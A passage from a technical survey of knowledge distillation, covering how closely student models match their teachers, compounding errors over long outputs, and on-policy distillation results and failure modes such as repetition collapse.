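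In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025), Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues varied the amount of data the student received. With a tenth of the CIFAR-100 training set, a student trained on labels scored 35.4%, and distillation added 25.5 points. With the full set, the label-trained student scored 74.4%, and distillation added only 2.1 points. Across several datasets and data sizes, the students that gained most generally also had the largest increases in agreement with the teacher, though agreement never reached 100%.

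Lanzillotta and colleagues present this as a revision of the 2021 conclusions, but the results are quite compatible. A student that would score 35% on its own is far behind a teacher trained on ten times the data, so moving towards the teacher's answers mostly means moving towards the right ones. When both have the same data, the gap is small, and the student has less to gain from a closer match.

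Other work from 2025 gives less support to the idea that students copy much from their teachers. In *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) trained more than 4,000 models. In their main experiments, the teacher and student had the same architecture and starting weights. They also trained a control network from those weights on true labels, with the data in a different order. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the distilled students disagreed with the teacher on 15.1% of test images and the controls on 15.3%. The teacher's soft targets therefore added almost no agreement beyond what the shared starting weights, architecture and data produced.

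The result changed when the teacher was trained on randomly distorted images. Disagreement was 13.6% for distilled students and 19.6% for controls. The original teacher classified 99.98% of its training images correctly and with very low loss, so its soft targets were almost the same as the labels. The new teacher classified 84% of its training images correctly, so its probabilities contained more for a student to copy, including its errors.

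Mason-Williams and colleagues also replaced the teacher with a target that gave every class the same probability. This target contains no information about the images, yet students trained on a mixture of it and the true labels were often the most accurate. With the new TinyImageNet teacher, for example, they scored up to 65.7%, against 64.4% for the best distilled students. This supports the regularisation explanation, but only for fairly small gains. Lanzillotta and colleagues found that a similar method, label smoothing, never added more than 0.6 points on CIFAR-100, even with the small datasets where distillation added up to 25.

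The studies disagree about temperature. Stanton and colleagues got closer copies at a temperature of 4 than at 1, while Mason-Williams and colleagues found that higher temperatures reduced how much the student took from the teacher. A developer who wants a faithful copy would have to test the effect of temperature for each teacher and student pair.

### Students much smaller than their teachers

Capacity matters more when the student is far smaller or weaker than the teacher, which researchers call the capacity gap problem. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) defines the gap as the observation that distillation can give poor results when the two models' capabilities differ substantially. The models may differ in size or in style, such as when a teacher reasons at much greater length than the student can manage.

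The strongest teacher is not always the best one for a small student. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes scaling laws that Busbridge and colleagues fitted in 2025. For a student of fixed size and a fixed number of training tokens, better teachers helped up to a point, beyond which a still better teacher could make the student worse. More training changed which teacher was best, so the gap between student and teacher depends on the training budget as well as on size.

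Several mechanisms may explain why students don't match their teachers. *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026) points out that larger image classifiers separate similar classes more sharply, so their probabilities approach hard labels and contain less information about how classes relate. In *Rethinking the Dark Knowledge and Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss in Knowledge Distillation*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) explain that the KL loss doesn't directly protect the order in which the teacher ranks classes. Probabilities must add up to one, so raising one class's probability lowers others, and a student that can't match every value may end up ranking the classes differently from its teacher.

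These papers mostly concern the student's accuracy, but the jet-tagging study also measured how far each student was from its teacher. The task is to identify which particle produced a spray of debris in a collider. With students of about 200,000 parameters, distillation reduced this distance, measured by forward KL, for all 30 combinations of teacher and student, by more than half on average. The researchers then tried smaller students with a teacher of 2.1 million parameters. Distillation still brought a transformer with 16,000 parameters closer to the teacher, but one with 1,200 ended up as far away as the same network trained without a teacher, and no more accurate. Distillation did bring an 1,800-parameter student of a different design, with some of the physics built in, a little closer.

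This qualifies the 2021 finding. Capacity wasn't the main obstacle for a ResNet-56, but it was for a student about 1,700 times smaller than its teacher. Language-model developers rarely use students that small relative to their teachers. Nemotron 3.5 Ultra, for instance, is less than five times the size of Super. But imitating a language model is far harder than sorting particle jets into two classes, so capacity may become the limit at a quite different ratio.

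Results for less extreme pairs still suggest that optimisation is part of the problem. Yaşar (2026), in *Student Capacity Moderates Knowledge Distillation Effectiveness*, distilled ResNets on CIFAR-10, a ten-class relative of CIFAR-100. Agreement with the teacher was about the same for every pair, whether or not distillation had improved accuracy. Students trained to match the teacher's internal features matched its output probabilities more closely than students trained on the outputs. So these students had the capacity to copy the teacher more closely than they did when trained on its outputs.

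### Language models

A language model has many more chances to differ from its teacher, because it chooses among thousands of tokens at every step. Verbii and Lee (2026), in *The Distributional View of Knowledge Distillation*, measured this for small Pythia models by comparing students trained on written answers alone with students that also matched the teacher's probabilities. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts new text, and lower is better. It is the exponential of the average cross-entropy.

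| Measure | 31M student, 160M teacher | 70M student, 410M teacher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Teacher's perplexity | 10.66 | 9.60 |
| Student's perplexity, text only | 10.76 | 11.09 |
| Student's perplexity, distilled | 11.92 | 10.59 |
| Top-token agreement, text only | 52.8% | 46.8% |
| Top-token agreement, distilled | 55.0% | 48.8% |
| Forward KL per token, text only | 1.16 | 1.59 |
| Forward KL per token, distilled | 0.98 | 1.43 |

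The smaller student could predict almost as well as its teacher without distillation, and distillation made it match the teacher more closely but predict less well. The larger student's teacher was clearly better than the student, and distillation improved both the student's match to the teacher and its predictions. Image classifiers showed the same pattern, though the evidence here comes from only one pair of models for each case.

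In both pairs, distillation raised agreement by only about two percentage points, and the distilled students' top token still differed from the teacher's around half the time. Their KL was roughly 100 times the 0.01 nats per token in the earlier worked example, and even 0.01 was too large for a useful guarantee. The conditions for copying were weak, since the students were trained on only 3,000 examples and half of their loss came from the written answers. A large student trained for a long time should match its teacher more closely.

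Agreement on final answers can look much higher. In *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) distilled Qwen and Llama models into students with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and tested them on 19 tasks. On two sets of arithmetic problems, small Qwen students agreed with a 14-billion-parameter teacher on 89.1% and 94.5% of answers. This is weak evidence of copying because the problems were easy.

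Ramesh and colleagues found little relation between a student's accuracy and its agreement with the teacher. On two of the six maths tests, the more accurate students agreed with the teacher significantly less. Size may explain some of this, since larger students tend to be more accurate and also agreed less with their teachers. How closely the wording of a student's reasoning matched its teacher's was also almost unrelated to accuracy. A student can evidently reach the right answers through reasoning its teacher would not have used, and checking only the final answers would miss this.

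The students were still learning from their teachers. When the researchers added heavy random noise to the logits of a 3-billion-parameter teacher, the maths score of its smallest student fell from 55.9% to 5.9%. The capacity gap also appeared: the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen student did best with a 7-billion-parameter teacher rather than the 14-billion one.

Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Traps and Guards*, measured how far apart released models are before distillation. They sampled responses from the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and compared its probabilities with those of the 12-billion version. Reverse KL averaged 0.12 nats per token on a set of maths problems and 0.78 on a set of open-ended requests, which came to 135 and 396 nats over complete responses. A total of 13.8 nats is enough for a student to always produce an output that its teacher produces one time in a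 million. Distillation would therefore have to remove about 90% of the KL on the maths problems and 97% on the open-ended requests before the remaining KL ruled out such a change.

Larger teachers did not always differ more from the student. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma differed more from the small model than the 12-billion one did, but on most tasks a Qwen3 student differed slightly less from a 32-billion-parameter teacher than from an 8-billion one.

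Much of this divergence may be harmless. When Zhan and colleagues broke down the KL by token, most of it came from common words such as "the" in places where they were very unlikely to appear. The models gave these words slightly different probabilities, and the many small differences added up. A student could therefore have a high KL and still write much like its teacher. But a rare harmful output may also begin with a very unlikely token, so a developer can't ignore that part of the distribution.

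## How small errors grow over a long output

The small Pythia students and their teachers assigned the highest probability to different next tokens roughly half the time. Most of these differences are probably harmless, since there are usually several good ways to continue a sentence. But each token the student generates becomes part of its input for later tokens, so one bad token can affect everything that follows.

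Training on the teacher's written answers gives a student little practice at continuing after its own mistakes. Suppose the teacher solves arithmetic problems step by step and makes no errors, so the student is trained on thousands of correct calculations and no wrong ones. If the student later writes 7 × 8 = 54, it has to continue a kind of text that never appeared in its training, and further mistakes become more likely.

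Robotics researchers met this problem first, in behaviour cloning, where a program learns to act by predicting a demonstrator's recorded actions. A program that has cloned a good driver can steer well from the middle of the lane, but it may steer badly once it has drifted to the edge. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) treats text generation as a special case of behaviour cloning, in which the situation is the text so far and each action adds the next token. Results about behaviour cloning therefore often apply to distilled language models.

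### Why the cost can grow with the square of the length

Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the total penalty from these errors can grow quadratically with the horizon H, the number of steps. Suppose the teacher is deterministic, meaning it always takes the same action in a given situation. In the situations the teacher reaches, the student takes a different action with probability ε. Each step off course adds a penalty of 1.

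Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give an informal version of the argument. The student makes its first error at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). If it is lost from then on, it spends the remaining H − t + 1 steps off course. The expected cost is

Σₜ (H − t + 1) · ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) ≤ min(H, εH²)

One factor of H comes from the number of chances to go wrong, and the other from the number of steps left to spoil.

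If a student has an error rate of ε = 0.001 per token and writes an output of H = 1,000 tokens, it departs from the teacher at least once with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. It spends an average of 368 tokens off course if it never recovers, but only εH, or one token, if it recovers at once.

| Steps (H) | Chance of any departure | Steps off course, instant recovery | Steps off course, each lapse lasts 20 steps | Steps off course, no recovery |
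| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1 | 1.8 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1 | 19 | 368 |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 10 | 196 | 9,001 |

Lengthening the output from 100 to 1,000 steps multiplies the total error by 75 if the student never recovers from a mistake, but only by about 10 if it recovers, even slowly. The same error rate can therefore do little harm or ruin the output, depending on what the student does after a mistake.

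The quadratic growth can happen. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts a sequence, using its own previous output as input. The paper's formula for the expected number of mistakes matches a string of yes-or-no answers in which each depends on the last, so a mistake makes every later answer wrong until a second mistake reverses it. At ε = 0.001 and H = 1,000, the formula gives 284 expected mistakes.

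These examples assume a student with a given error rate and do not show that training would produce one. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that behaviour cloning learns Ross and Bagnell's example perfectly from a single demonstration. But they also constructed harder tasks on which no method can avoid quadratic growth in loss. With |S| possible situations and N demonstrations, every learner's loss on some task is at least on the order of |S|H²/N, because the learner has to guess in situations that no demonstration covered.

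### Asking the teacher about the student's own situations

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It collects the teacher's advice in situations that the student reaches:

1. Record the teacher at work and train a first student on its actions.
2. Let the student act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the teacher what it would do in each of them.
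4. Add the answers to the dataset, train a new student on all of it, and return to step 2.

After enough rounds, the developer keeps the student that performs best in validation. The teacher can also take some of the actions in early rounds, because a poor first student may end up in situations that later students will never encounter.

For a student trained this way, Ross and colleagues prove a bound of the form

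J(student) ≤ J(teacher) + u · H · ε + a constant

J is the expected total cost. The error rate ε now covers the situations that students reach during training, rather than those the teacher reaches. u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. The proof of the bound supposes that the student hands over to the teacher partway through the task. Moving the handover one step later raises J by at most u times the chance of an error at that step, and summing over all H steps gives uHε.

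The size of u depends on how well a mistake can be corrected. A driver who drifts towards the edge of the road can steer back, so u is small and the bound grows only in proportion to H. Even the best driver can't recover after driving off a cliff, so in that case u can be as large as H and the bound is quadratic again. Some harmful actions by a language model are also irreversible. For example, it can't unsend an email by generating more tokens.

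DAgger outperformed earlier methods in a kart racing game, where a human demonstrated the steering, and in Super Mario Bros., where a planning program demonstrated the play. But Rajaraman and colleagues' lower bound holds even for learners that can query the teacher during training, so querying doesn't help in the worst case. DAgger's advantage therefore depends on mistakes being recoverable.

Recent work on language-model agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, suggests that many of their mistakes are recoverable. In an experiment in *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* (2026), a teacher took over from an untrained student at points late in the student's attempts, where the two disagreed most. The teacher did better than the student in every environment in the experiment. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) describes a training method that uses the teacher's ability to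 recover directly, by having the student begin a task and the teacher complete it from some point onwards.

### When the length does not matter

For years, the quadratic bound was a standard reason to prefer methods like DAgger to plain behaviour cloning. In 2024, Foster, Block and Misra showed that the bound is too loose for a student trained with log loss, the loss used in ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Under certain assumptions, the number of demonstrations the student needs doesn't grow with H.

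A longer output gives an imperfect student more chances to go wrong, but it also tests the student at more points during training. Suppose training selects from a million candidate students, one of which copies a deterministic teacher perfectly. A candidate that makes independent errors at a rate of 0.001 per token has about a two in a billion chance (0.999²⁰⁰⁰⁰) of matching 20 teacher outputs of 1,000 tokens each. Those 20 demonstrations would therefore almost certainly eliminate every candidate with that error rate, including the student that spent 368 steps off course. If the outputs were only 10 tokens long, the same candidate would match all 20 with a probability of 82%.

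The general result uses the squared Hellinger distance between the student's and teacher's distributions over complete outputs:

D² = Σ (√S(y) − √T(y))²

With M candidate students and n demonstrations, Foster and colleagues' guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

D² ≤ 2 ln(M/δ)/n

Because log loss adds up over tokens, training selects the student that assigns the highest probability to the teacher's complete outputs. How well this works depends on the number of teacher outputs used for training, not on their length.

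The guarantee needs several assumptions:

- Some setting of the student's parameters reproduces the teacher exactly. This is realizability.
- Training finds the setting with the lowest log loss.
- The demonstrations are independent, unfiltered samples from the teacher, on the same kinds of prompts that the student will face.
- The range of possible students does not grow with H. Language models help here by using the same weights at every position.
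- The total reward for an output has a fixed maximum, such as 1 for a correct answer. If a student can earn up to 1 at every step, the possible loss grows with H again.

The last two assumptions explain why this result is compatible with Rajaraman and colleagues' quadratic lower bound. In their setting, rewards can add up to H and the learner may need a separate rule for every step. Each of these contributes a factor of H.

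A stochastic teacher, which chooses among several actions at random, is harder to copy than a deterministic one. A single disagreement shows that the student is wrong if the teacher is deterministic, but if the teacher is stochastic, the student may have picked another of the teacher's usual choices. It also takes many samples to tell a 50% chance from a 51% chance. If each output earns a score between 0 and 1, the student's average score is at most D below the teacher's in general, and at most 4D² below when the teacher is deterministic.

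With a million candidate students and a 1% chance that the guarantee fails, limiting the possible loss in score to 0.001 takes about 147,000 demonstrations from a deterministic teacher, or about 37 million from a stochastic one. The second figure can be much lower if the teacher's random choices have little effect on its score. Real networks have far more than a million possible settings, so the theory replaces M, the number of candidates, with a measure of how many meaningfully different students there are.

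Foster and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions such as recoverability, querying the teacher cannot improve on log-loss cloning in the worst case. In their experiments on control tasks, where the students could represent their teachers, performance depended little on the horizon.

This removes length as an obstacle, but rare harm is still difficult to rule out. If the teacher does something harmful once in a million outputs, then with 10,000 demonstrations and the same million candidates, the bound on D² still allows a rate of about 0.4% in the student. Lowering that limit to two in a million would take more than 200 million demonstrations. Training may also fail to find the best setting. In the 2021 experiments on image classifiers, a perfect copy of the teacher existed, but the optimiser never reached it from a random start.

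### Students that cannot represent their teacher

A student much smaller than its teacher usually cannot reproduce the teacher exactly, a problem researchers call misspecification. Rohatgi and colleagues give distillation into a weaker student as an example, and ask how much worse the trained student can be than the best student available. With log loss, the gap can grow with the output length, H. If the best student has a squared Hellinger distance of ε² from the teacher, training can select one whose squared distance is on the order of ε²H, up to a constant limit. This can happen even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

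Suppose a deterministic teacher writes 1,000 tokens for each prompt, and training can produce either of two students. The patchy student copies the teacher perfectly except on one prompt in 10,000, where it gives each of the teacher's tokens a probability of 1%. The shaky student gives each of the teacher's tokens a probability of 99.96% on every prompt.

| | Patchy student | Shaky student |
| --- | --- | --- |
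| Outputs that differ from the teacher's | 0.01% | 33% |
| Average log loss per output, in nats | 0.46 | 0.40 |

Training selects the shaky student, even though it departs from the teacher in a third of its outputs. Each failure adds about 4,600 nats to the patchy student's loss, because log loss penalizes every token after the output goes wrong. With 10-token outputs, training would still select the shaky student, but only 0.4% of its outputs would differ from the teacher's.

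Rohatgi and colleagues' measure averages over prompts, so the patchy student scores as a much better copy, even though an attacker who found its bad prompt could exploit that prompt every time.

Changing the loss may not avoid the problem. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any method that trains by adding up a separate loss for each token must, on some task, end up with a squared distance at least on the order of H times the best available. This holds even for methods that know the teacher's probabilities exactly. But the proof assumes separate parameters for each position, unlike a language model, and the best student in its construction is already extremely close to the teacher, with a squared distance of 2^(−H). For 1,000 tokens that is about 10^(−301), so multiplying it by 1,000 has no practical effect. The result for ordinary log loss is more worrying, because there the best student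 can differ from the teacher by a realistic amount.

A loss that judges complete outputs can avoid the factor of H. One of Rohatgi and colleagues' proposals needs the teacher's probabilities, which a developer distilling its own model usually has. For each of the teacher's outputs y, training maximises

log( S(y) + T(y) )

The sum is never smaller than the teacher's probability, so the student's loss on any single output can exceed a perfect copy's by at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats. In the example, the patchy student's average loss falls to 0.00007 nats and the shaky student's to 0.18, so training selects the patchy one. However, this loss no longer splits into a sum over tokens, and Rohatgi and colleagues don't expect it to be practical to optimise in general. They also show, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm that sees only the teacher's text can keep the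 factor nearly constant as outputs get longer, even for a simple class of language models.

### Evidence on what causes the errors to compound

Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, tested a case of misspecification with a simple simulated walker, a simulated dog and a simulated humanoid. The teacher had access to the complete state of the simulation, while the student received only the last three observations, which weren't always enough to predict the teacher's action. The researchers varied the horizon from 50 to 450 steps and adjusted the scores for length. Behaviour cloning got markedly worse as the horizon grew, while DAgger worsened less.

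Foster and colleagues had found that horizon had little effect on similar tasks. Song and colleagues conclude that misspecification may be a more fundamental cause of compounding error than a shortage of demonstrations. This comparison only partly tests what happens when a small language model copies a large one, because it is between two separate studies and these students lacked information rather than parameters.

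Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on language models in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*. They distilled a Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters into one with 270 million, using school maths problems. Every method that trained the student on its own outputs clearly beat training on the teacher's written answers. On a synthetic task, adding 31 numbers modulo 7, the student could represent its teacher by design, and training on the teacher's written answers worked fastest. The theory of misspecification would predict this contrast, though the two tasks differ in many other ways.

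Misspecification can't be the whole explanation, because, as Sriraman and colleagues note, training on the student's own outputs also tends to work better when teacher and student share the same architecture. They suggest that the teacher's mistakes are part of the cause. In their model, the teacher takes a random wrong action with probability η at each step, and the student should learn to do what the teacher would have done without these errors. If the student learns only from answers the teacher has written, the number it needs can grow in proportion to (1 − η)^(−H), where H is the number of steps. With η = 0.01 and 1,000 steps, only one answer in about 23,000 contains no error. If the same unreliable teacher instead supplies actions for situations the student reaches itself, the requirement grows only polynomially with H.

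One experiment tested this on the addition task with an unreliable teacher. At each token, the teacher had a 20% chance of making its first error, after which it wrote random tokens. The student learned nothing from training on the teacher's written answers, even after more than a million examples. Standard on-policy distillation also failed. The student reached perfect accuracy with a variant in which it always wrote its most likely token and the teacher gave feedback on each step.

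The exponential penalty arises because the student has to outperform the teacher it observes. If the student only has to match the teacher, including the teacher's mistakes, Foster and colleagues' guarantee can still apply, provided the other assumptions hold.

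## Training the student on its own outputs

On-policy distillation brings the idea behind DAgger to language models. The student writes the practice text and the teacher scores it. One round of training has five steps:

1. The student writes a rollout for each prompt in a batch.
2. The teacher computes the probability it would have given to each token, based on the text before it. The teacher writes nothing, so one pass over the rollout is enough.
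3. Each token gets a score, ln T(token) − ln S(token), where T and S are the teacher's and student's probabilities.
4. An update makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely.
5. The updated student writes new rollouts.

The loose student from the earlier example completed "The meeting is on" with "Monday" or "Tuesday" 35% of the time each and "fire" 30% of the time. "Monday" scores ln(0.50/0.35) = 0.36, "Tuesday" scores 0.34, and "fire" scores ln(0.01/0.30) = −3.40. The average score over the words the student produces is −0.78. This is the negative of the student's reverse KL, so raising the average score lowers the reverse KL.

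The usual version updates the student on each token without accounting for that token's effect on later ones. Piskorz and colleagues point out that this update is not the true gradient of the reverse KL between complete outputs, because it omits how a change in the student alters the text it will write next.

### A teacher with two good answers

The direction of KL matters most when the student can't copy the teacher exactly. Suppose a user asks for a large city in California. The teacher answers "Los Angeles" or "San Francisco" with probability 0.49 each, and gives 0.01 each to the muddled names "Los Francisco" and "San Angeles". The student is so simple that its second word can't depend on its first.

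| Model | Los Angeles | San Francisco | Muddled names | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teacher | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Best student by forward KL | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.27 |
| Best student by reverse KL | 0.95 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 2.96 | 0.67 |

The student with the lowest forward KL names both cities, but half its answers are places that don't exist. The student with the lowest reverse KL settles on one city and almost never names the other, though either city would score equally well. Researchers call forward KL mode-covering and reverse KL mode-seeking. A student that could copy the teacher exactly would have zero KL in both directions.

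Reverse KL looks like the safer choice here because it penalises the student for answers the teacher avoids. But on-policy training seldom restores an answer the student has stopped giving, since the student has to write a token before the teacher can score it. *Mismatch Matters* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined tokens that the teacher favoured and the student neglected. With four rollouts per prompt, 95.5% of these tokens had less than a 1% chance of appearing. When the researchers trained the student directly on these tokens, its average score on maths problems rose from 6.9% to 18.3%.

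The same weakness can prevent a student from learning a teacher's unwanted habits. Piskorz and colleagues told a teacher to reason only in Spanish. Almost all students trained with forward KL, or on the teacher's text, switched to Spanish, while those trained with reverse KL on their own text mostly stayed in English. The researchers suggest that the teacher still assigned high probability to English continuations when given English text, so the student could match it without changing language.

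### From translation to reasoning models

*Autoregressive Knowledge Distillation through Imitation Learning* (2020) describes an early version of this approach for machine translation. The researchers first had a strong translation model complete a weaker model's partial translations, to check that the strong model could improve on text it hadn't written. In 2023, two methods applied the idea to large language models. GKD compares the student's and teacher's next-token probabilities on the student's responses, and can use any of several divergences to do so. MiniLLM minimises reverse KL over complete outputs, using techniques from reinforcement learning.

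The method spread after Alibaba's Qwen team used it for Qwen3 in 2025. *On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 report from the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, reproduces the Qwen team's comparison. The comparison uses AIME, an American school mathematics competition, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | GPU hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
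| Off-policy distillation | 55.0% | 55.6% | not reported |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| Or then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

Reinforcement learning usually gives one reward for a whole answer, while a teacher scores every token, which helps explain the lower cost.

Thinking Machines Lab ran a similar experiment on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model. Fine-tuning on another model's answers to 400,000 prompts took it to 60% on AIME 2024. On-policy distillation then raised it to 70% in about 150 steps, which covered roughly 77,000 prompts with four rollouts each. By extrapolation, further fine-tuning would have needed about 2 million prompts to reach the same score. On-policy distillation used about a ninth of the computation, or a thirtieth if generating the teacher's answers is counted too. These ratios depend on the extrapolation and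 assume a 32-billion-parameter teacher, although the lab used the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, which worked slightly better.

Another experiment used distillation to undo drift. Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on a mixture of company documents and chat data. The model's score on questions about the documents rose from 18% to 36%, but its score for following instructions fell from 85% to 79%. On-policy distillation, with the original Qwen3-8B as teacher, then brought the instruction-following score back up to 83% and raised the document score to 41%.

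Off-policy imitation can cause drift even when the student and teacher are the same model. When the lab fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on a fixed set of the model's own responses, the model got worse at following instructions at every practical learning rate. This is probably because each batch differs slightly from the model's full distribution, so each update moves the model a little, and the saved responses then no longer match what it would write.

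It is less clear how much of the benefit comes from the student's own text. Piskorz and colleagues separately varied who wrote the training text, the direction of KL and the learning rate, using 8-billion-parameter teachers and 1-billion-parameter students. The best average accuracy was 72% with the student's text and 73% with the teacher's. Forward KL gave 71–73% across all the other settings, while reverse KL ranged from 35% to 72%. On unrelated tests, students lost at most 1.3 points at the lower learning rate and 11 to 14 points at the higher one, regardless of who wrote the text.

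Training on the student's own text raised accuracy by 10 to 15% on harder versions of an arithmetic task. In the main comparison, the teachers' answers averaged only about 100 tokens, so the students' errors had little chance to compound. On a task with answers of about 600 tokens, training with reverse KL on the student's own text did best, but the researchers ran each condition only once.

### Guidance that fades as the text gets longer

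The teacher has to evaluate text it didn't write, and its evaluations can get worse as that text gets longer. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, collected student attempts at maths problems that ran past 16,000 tokens. They cut each attempt off at several points and had the teacher finish it from each one. The teacher's accuracy was 37 percentage points above the student's after 1,000 tokens of student text, but only 2 points above after 16,000. Choosing such long attempts probably exaggerates the decline, because they have often already gone wrong.

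*Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (Liu, Lou and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with a 1.5-billion-parameter student and a 32-billion-parameter teacher. As the student's text grew longer, the teacher became less accurate and less confident about the next token, although it stayed much more confident when continuing its own text. A teacher that rates many tokens about equally gives the student little guidance in choosing among them. The decline isn't universal, since in *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* the teacher still outperformed the student when the teacher took over late in agent tasks.

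Longer practice outputs can therefore make training worse. In Li and colleagues' experiments, limits of 3,000 and 7,000 tokens worked best. Training became unstable late on with limits of 10,000 and 15,000. In the 15,000-token run, the instability began at the end of the outputs and spread towards the start. Liu and colleagues' student scored 45.8% on AIME 2024 with a limit of 9,000 tokens and 43.3% with 39,000. An extra reward for tokens that kept the teacher confident raised the 39,000-token score to 46.3%. When the researchers made this reward ten times larger, the student began to repeat itself, because repetition also makes the teacher confident.

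### Agreement on text that has gone wrong

Studies from 2026 show why a low reverse KL can mislead, although Thinking Machines Lab called the measure "unhackable" on the grounds that a low value always means the teacher assigns the behaviour a high probability. The teacher's probability for each token depends on all the text before it, so a bad token can be a likely continuation of bad text.

Yu and colleagues describe a student that repeated "You are a helpful assistant." over and over. As the repetitions continued, the student and teacher both predicted another one more confidently, and the median KL between them fell to 0.0004 nats per token. In a controlled test, repeating a phrase sixteen times cut the KL by a factor of 63. When the teacher continued the student's loops, it kept repeating in 93% of cases. The share of rollouts with such loops rose from 16.8% to 48.4% over training.

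Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026) report a collapse in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on the scores of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher, then compared the answers that the base model, the trained student and the teacher gave to AIME problems.

| | Teacher | Student before | Student after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers | 19.6% | 0.2% | 5.4% |
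| Answers that hit the length limit | 2.1% | 4.1% | 99.4% |
| Severely repetitive answers | 0% | 4.2% | 38.0% |

The training loss fell as smoothly as in a successful run. Before training began, the teacher already gave its best scores to the student's overlong, repetitive answers, even though it almost never wrote such answers. When most scores are negative, training lowers the probability of most tokens, and those with scores near zero lose the least. Repetitive loops therefore became more likely relative to other outputs. Leaving out rollouts that hit the length limit raised average accuracy by 3.1 points.

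A per-token average can easily hide a gap this large between student and teacher. The trained student hit the length limit in 99.4% of its answers and the teacher in 2.1%. A difference this large in a yes-or-no outcome implies a reverse KL of at least 3.8 nats per output. Averaged over the experiment's limit of 8,192 tokens, that minimum is less than 0.0005 nats per token. The reverse KL of complete outputs would have revealed the gap, so the "unhackable" claim is sounder for totals than for per-token averages.

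Mistakes in reasoning can go uncorrected in the same way. Thinking Machines Lab's report includes a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan, which a student treated as plain arithmetic because it overlooked that ice melts. The teacher penalised the phrases that led to the mistake, but not the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from them.

In *Correcting or Continuing?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when such cases dominate. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student only on problems it often failed. Its accuracy fell in all eight configurations, while the KL kept decreasing. With a weaker student and easier problems, the same training raised accuracy from 43.6% to 48.2%. The eight drops are weaker evidence than they seem, because the main test had only 30 problems, one configuration used no teacher and another imitated reference solutions. The researchers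 ran only one configuration three times, and its accuracy changed by −20, −6.7 and 0 points.

One remedy is to stop a rollout once the student and teacher have agreed for too long. Xin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the KL Agreement Trap in On-Policy Distillation*, found long stretches of low KL in more than 60% of the rollouts they examined. That share depends heavily on their threshold for "low", which they set from recent rollouts, and low KL can also mean the student is reasoning correctly. Still, stopping at these stretches shortened rollouts by 60% and raised average accuracy from 30.3% to 31.1%.

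### Training that stops short of the teacher

In other runs, the student stops learning while it is still far from its teacher. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares seven pairs of models over 200 updates each. The loss approximates the reverse KL at each token, using the student's 16 most likely tokens.

| Student | Teacher | Starting loss | Lowest loss | Accuracy gap closed |
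| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | Same model after reinforcement learning | 0.120 | 0.001 | 77.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B | 0.136 | 0.081 | 13.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B after reinforcement learning | 0.263 | 0.092 | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | 0.099 | 0.069 | 14.3% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | Same model after reinforcement learning | 0.455 | 0.017 | 70.7% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | Skywork-7B | 0.210 | 0.131 | 20.2% |
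| R1-Distill-1.5B | R1-Distill-7B | 0.136 | 0.089 | 15.6% |

The loss fell by 96% or more when the teacher was made from the student itself, but with larger teachers it fell by 30% to 65% and then levelled off. In the larger-teacher runs the researchers examined closely, an estimate of the learning signal, based on the size of the gradient, dropped about tenfold while more than 60% of the loss remained. They did not establish why. Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers first had rescued a failing run for Li and colleagues, but it did not help in the two student-teacher pairs tested here.

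Zhao and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, training recovers the teacher if its weights are close enough to the student's starting weights. This fits Stanton and colleagues' experiment with image classifiers, in which the student became a nearly perfect copy of its teacher only when it started part of the way towards the teacher's weights. A developer who wants a close copy may therefore get one more easily from a teacher derived from the student than from a stronger but unrelated teacher.

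### Why similar text can produce very different updates

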